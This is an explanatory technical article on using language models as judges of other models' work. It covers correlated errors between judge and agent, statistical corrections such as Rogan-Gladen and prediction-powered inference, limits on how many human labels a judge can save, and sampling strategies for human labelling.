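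Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern. In Gorbett and colleagues' work on simple false statements, errors were correlated even between models from different families, though less strongly than within a family.

For example, in one hospital case, a patient with liver disease was admitted with confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Doctors would normally test the fluid for infection, but the records contained no such test, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection. The correct verdict was that data was missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and 12 of them answered "yes", with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Those 12 included systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as three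 open-weight models. Any one of them would probably have approved another's answer if asked to check it.

The case fits a pattern found in all 16 systems, which were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have held back than to hold back when the records settled the question. The first error rate ranged from 21.3% to 55.3%, and the second from 7.3% to 16.5%.

Giving the models more information may have helped more than using a model from a different developer would have. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered "yes" as contestants, but when they voted on the reference verdicts, they also had the detailed criteria for each possible answer. At least one of them must have voted for "missing data", unless this was one of the 11 cases that went to clinicians because the voters gave three different verdicts.

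A proposed judge is therefore worth testing before anyone relies on it, to see whether it catches the maker's actual mistakes. Agreement between the judge and the maker doesn't show this, for the same reason that agreement with a reference judge couldn't show that a script was reliable.

### Choosing among one's own attempts

A model can still get useful results by judging its own work. Sun and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it used the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) to choose among five of its own attempts at each task. At least one attempt succeeded on 86 of the 89 tasks, so a perfect judge would have scored 96.6%.

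Measuring how much the choosing helped requires the score for a single attempt. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives 82.7% for the July version of the model, and 0dev's *Independent Run Replicates DeepSeek V4 Flash's 82.7% Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a repeat with the same result over 445 trials. That is five attempts at each of 89 tasks, so these could be the attempts that DeepSeek chose among, but nothing confirms it. If 82.7% is the right baseline, self-judging added 5.3 percentage points.

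In a similar test on an earlier version of the benchmark, a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5.

| Attempts by | Judge | One attempt | Chosen from five | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Itself | 82.7% (probable) | 88.0% | 96.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

The shares are equal partly by coincidence, because the agents and the judges differ in ability. Still, using a different model to judge the output than the one that produced it had no visible advantage.

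Sun and colleagues' comparison points the same way, since GPT-5.6 Luna chose among DeepSeek's attempts less accurately than DeepSeek had. If the 82.7% baseline comes from these same attempts, random picks would on average have been right on about 23.6 of the 36 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, so Luna's 24 correct choices were hardly better than chance. But DeepSeek may have done better because its scores came from the probabilities it assigned to its output, while Luna wrote out its scores as text.

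Self-preference is unlikely to affect which of the five attempts the judge prefers in this kind of task, because they all come from the same model. Mistakes that the model makes every time can still mislead the judge.

Choosing the best attempt is also easier than deciding whether that attempt is acceptable. On the three tasks where all five attempts failed, a judge that only ranks attempts will still put a failed one first. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) notes that even the strongest models often can't reliably tell whether their own answers are correct. It also found that training models to check their answers improved both the checking and the answers. A company could reasonably let a model pick its best attempt, then send that attempt to a test suite or another evaluator before accepting it.

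## How many human labels does a trustworthy judge need?

LLM judges are far cheaper than people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers for their study of self-preference, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A company could have a judge mark all of its agent's work to estimate what share is acceptable, but that estimate may be badly wrong. If people also label a sample, the company can measure the judge's errors and correct the estimate, though the correction doesn't identify which outputs are acceptable.

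### Correcting the pass rate

Let r be the chance that the judge passes good work, and s the chance that it fails bad work. The judge passes a share r of the good work and a share 1 − s of the bad work, so:

observed rate = true rate × r + (1 − true rate) × (1 − s)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

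Suppose r = 0.95, s = 0.85 and the judge passes 70% of the outputs. The estimated true pass rate is 0.55 / 0.80 = 68.75%. The observed rate is close to this only because the judge's errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 outputs, it wrongly fails about 34 good ones and wrongly passes about 47 bad ones. If the same judge passed 30% of another agent's outputs, the estimate would be 18.75%, and if it passed 90%, the estimate would be 93.75%. The observed rate is too high for weak agents and slightly too low for strong ones.

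The GPT-4.1 mini judge in Im's customer-service study had roughly r = 0.97 and s = 0.08. With these values, the denominator is only 0.05, so a one-point change in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 points. The judge would pass 92% of an agent's work if the agent always failed and 97% if it always succeeded.

Im's data show how little information such a judge provides. The judge passed 95.6% of all 2,160 conversations, which gives an estimate of 72% for the true pass rate. The human labels, weighted to represent the same conversations, put the true rate at 56.8%. The judge passed about 94.9% of that weighted sample, so a difference of 0.7 points in its pass rate accounts for nearly all of the gap between 72% and 56.8%.

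### How wide is the interval?

A team never knows r and s exactly, because it estimates them from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If θ is the estimated true rate, p the observed rate, n the number of outputs that only the judge marked, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad outputs in the human-labelled sample, then:

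variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the uncertainty in p, s and r. The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

In the first example, with 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the margin is ±5.8 points. A team that treated r and s as exact would report ±3.6 points. If the judge marked a million more outputs, the first term would fall almost to zero, but the margin would still be ±4.6 points, and only more human labels could reduce it further.

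Dividing by (r + s − 1)² makes weak judges nearly useless here. With the GPT-4.1 mini judge and 120 randomly chosen labels, the corrected interval would run from 0% to 100%. The same 120 labels without the judge would give a margin of about ±9 points.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but 200 would be a poor general target. In that example r = 0.9, s = 0.7 and the judge passes 30% of outputs, the same share it would pass if all of them were bad. The estimated share of good outputs is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upward. If the same judge passed 50%, the formula implies that the team would need about 880 labels, split equally between good and bad work. The team could get the same precision from about 340 labels without using the judge at all.

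This correction can be worse than not using a judge. When r and s are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that both must be above about 0.85 before the correction can beat the labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was good enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

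### Prediction-powered inference

A second method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to get valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the accuracy of the model that makes the predictions. For pass rates, the basic version is:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

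Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it passes 71% and people accept 69%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is two points too high, so we estimate that people would accept 70 − 2 = 68% of all 10,000 outputs.

With a poor judge, this adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

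With λ = 0.8, the estimate in the example is 69 − 0.8 = 68.2%. The method sets λ from the data. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, λ falls to zero, so in a large sample a bad judge does not make the estimate worse.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the weighted method with the Rogan-Gladen formula on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The weighted method gave much narrower 90% intervals, 27 to 30 points wide against 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen formula. But the labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula, so these judges were too weak to reduce the number of labels needed.

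Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for a different reason: it still works if the share of good work changes after the team has collected its labels, provided r and s stay the same. The newer method doesn't, because the judge's average error changes with that share. With r = 0.95 and s = 0.85, the judge overstates a true rate of 50% by five points but understates a true rate of 80% by one. If the true rate rose from 50% to 80% and the team still subtracted five points, it would report 74%. The team can avoid this error by labelling a random sample of the current outputs.

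### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no correction of this kind can save more than half of the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. Their theorem assumes the following:

- Both the human label and the judge's verdict are pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the model's outputs, and the judge marks those and any number of others.
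- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The judge matches the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at the task.

The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result that limits how precise any unbiased estimate can be, given the information in the data. Dorner and colleagues calculated this limit and found that prediction-powered inference with the best λ already reaches it. The largest share of labels that anyone can save is therefore ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For pass/fail verdicts this works out as:

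ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(r + s − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the last assumption. Dorner and colleagues express ρ² in terms of the judge's agreement with people, the gap between that agreement and the model's success rate, and s, then maximize it. ρ² is highest when the judge catches every failure and makes about as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, and the judge rejects the ten failures along with ten of the successes. Half of the judge's rejections are wrong, and ρ² is 0.44. If the model fails only one task in 100, and the judge rejects that failure and one success, ρ² is 0.495. It approaches one half as the model and the judge both improve.

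If a judge is no better at the task than the model under test, a team that would need 400 expert labels without the judge will still need at least 200 with it, however many verdicts it collects. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because the available judges are often no better than they are. In experiments on three benchmarks, judges often reduced the number of labels needed by much less than half. With pass/fail verdicts, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

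The limit is even lower if the judge shares all of the model's mistakes and adds some of its own. On yes/no questions, such a judge can save at most a ninth of the labels, and its raw scores rank better models lower. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, model A answers the same 80 and 5 more correctly, and model B answers the same 80 and 15 more correctly. The judge marks each model against its own answers. It agrees with A on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong, so A scores 95. B scores only 85, because the judge marks 15 of B's correct answers as wrong, compared with 5 of A's.

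### What falls outside the theorem?

Checking an answer against a reference is often easier than finding the answer, so a judge that has the reference can be much more accurate than the agent. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the bound rises from a factor of two to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could, in principle, make each human label as useful as four.

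The theorem also doesn't cover agents that fail most of their tasks, since the judge's agreement with people can easily exceed a low success rate. Agents often fail most tasks on difficult benchmarks when those benchmarks first appear. In these cases the theorem no longer guarantees that savings will be small, but they still may be.

The table applies the formula for ρ² to some of the judges discussed earlier. It lists the maximum saving in human labels from each judge, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible λ.

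| Judge | Agreement with people | r + s − 1 | Labels saved at most | Labels for ±5 points: alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worked example | 92% | 0.80 | 65% | 330 | 110 |
| GPT-4o on WebArena | 81% | 0.66 | 41% | 360 | 220 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Im's study | 74% | 0.47 | 22% | 380 | 290 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0.26 | 13% | 380 | 330 |
| GPT-4.1 mini in Im's study | 58% | 0.05 | 1% | 380 | 370 |

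All five judges agree with people more often than the agent succeeds, so the theorem doesn't apply to any of them, yet only the invented judge saves more than half of the human labels. Agreement is also a poor guide to how many labels a judge saves. Sol with the policy and GPT-4.1 mini agree with people equally often, but Sol's verdicts are more informative because it almost never passes bad work. The figures from Im's study are rough because they come from only 120 labelled conversations.

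A third way around the theorem is to choose which outputs people label instead of picking them at random. Most of the later work does this. Dorner and colleagues tried one version, dividing questions by subject and correcting each subject separately. Within subjects, the judge rarely saved more than half of the labels.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest way to improve on random sampling is to group outputs by the judge's score before sampling. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided outputs into ten groups with similar scores and labelled the same proportion of each at random. They averaged the human results, weighting each group by its size. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without these groups gave mean squared errors 7% to 62% higher for the same number of labels. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction of the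 kind described above reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Ten groups can be too many when there are few labels. With 100 labels on one dataset that already had four task categories, five groups per category worked better than ten.

The weighting is essential whenever a team labels a larger share of some groups than of others. In the *LongDS-Bench* audit, people accepted 203 of 225 answers that the judge had passed and nine of 225 that it had failed. Suppose the judge passes 20% of all answers. The right estimate of the share people would accept is 0.2 × 90.2% + 0.8 × 4% = 21.2%. Calculating r and s from the 450 answers as if they were a random sample, then applying the correction formula, would give 12.4%.

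Outputs on which a check and a judge disagree can be sampled as a separate group. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 100 disputed outputs and 100 of the others, accepting 40 and 72 respectively. The estimated overall acceptance rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 72% = 68.8%. Pooling the labels without these weights would give 56%. The sample needs random cases from the agreed group too, because the check and the judge can make the same mistakes.

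Another idea is to label more outputs where the judge is unsure and fewer where it is confident. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 systems that answer questions with citations. The method reduced the error for 13 of them, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one. For that system, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group were supported, so the method cut the group's labels from 25 to five. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported.

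More elaborate methods can do better in the right conditions. In one case in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), 144 chosen labels were as informative as 200 random ones. But according to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), such methods need good estimates of the judge's uncertainty, which are hard to get at the start. Using early labels to choose which cases to label next can also make a team overconfident. In Liu and colleagues' tests of one method that does this, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A team with no labels yet should probably use a few score groups and sample each in proportion to its size.

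The labels should come from people. Wahi reports that human experts scored only 15 of 54 test cases for a code-quality judge, and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. The judge's measured agreement was therefore mostly with another model.

#### When the agent or the judge changes

A new agent needs fresh labels, because r and s can change with the work being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured r + s − 1 for the same judge, Mistral Large, on two models' answers to biology questions, and found 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's labels to correct both models' scores can reverse which one appears better, and in this test it produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

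Even a smaller change can look like progress. Suppose that a company upgrades its agent and the judge from the first example starts passing 38% of bad work instead of 15%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports a gap about this large between weaker and stronger agents. If the true success rate stays at 68.75%, the judge will pass about 77% of the outputs. The old correction will turn this into an estimated success rate of about 78%, so the company would report a nine-point improvement that hadn't happened.

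Fiedler recommends estimating r + s − 1 separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing labels between models. This uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. Even if the confidence interval for the difference between models includes zero, that isn't enough to justify sharing, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

If a team changes the judge but not the agent, it can test the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled, as long as nobody used those labels to write or tune the new judge's prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that predictions look too accurate on data that helped to produce them, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. A team that studies its judge's mistakes to improve it should therefore keep some labels out of that work, or collect new ones before measuring the judge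 again.
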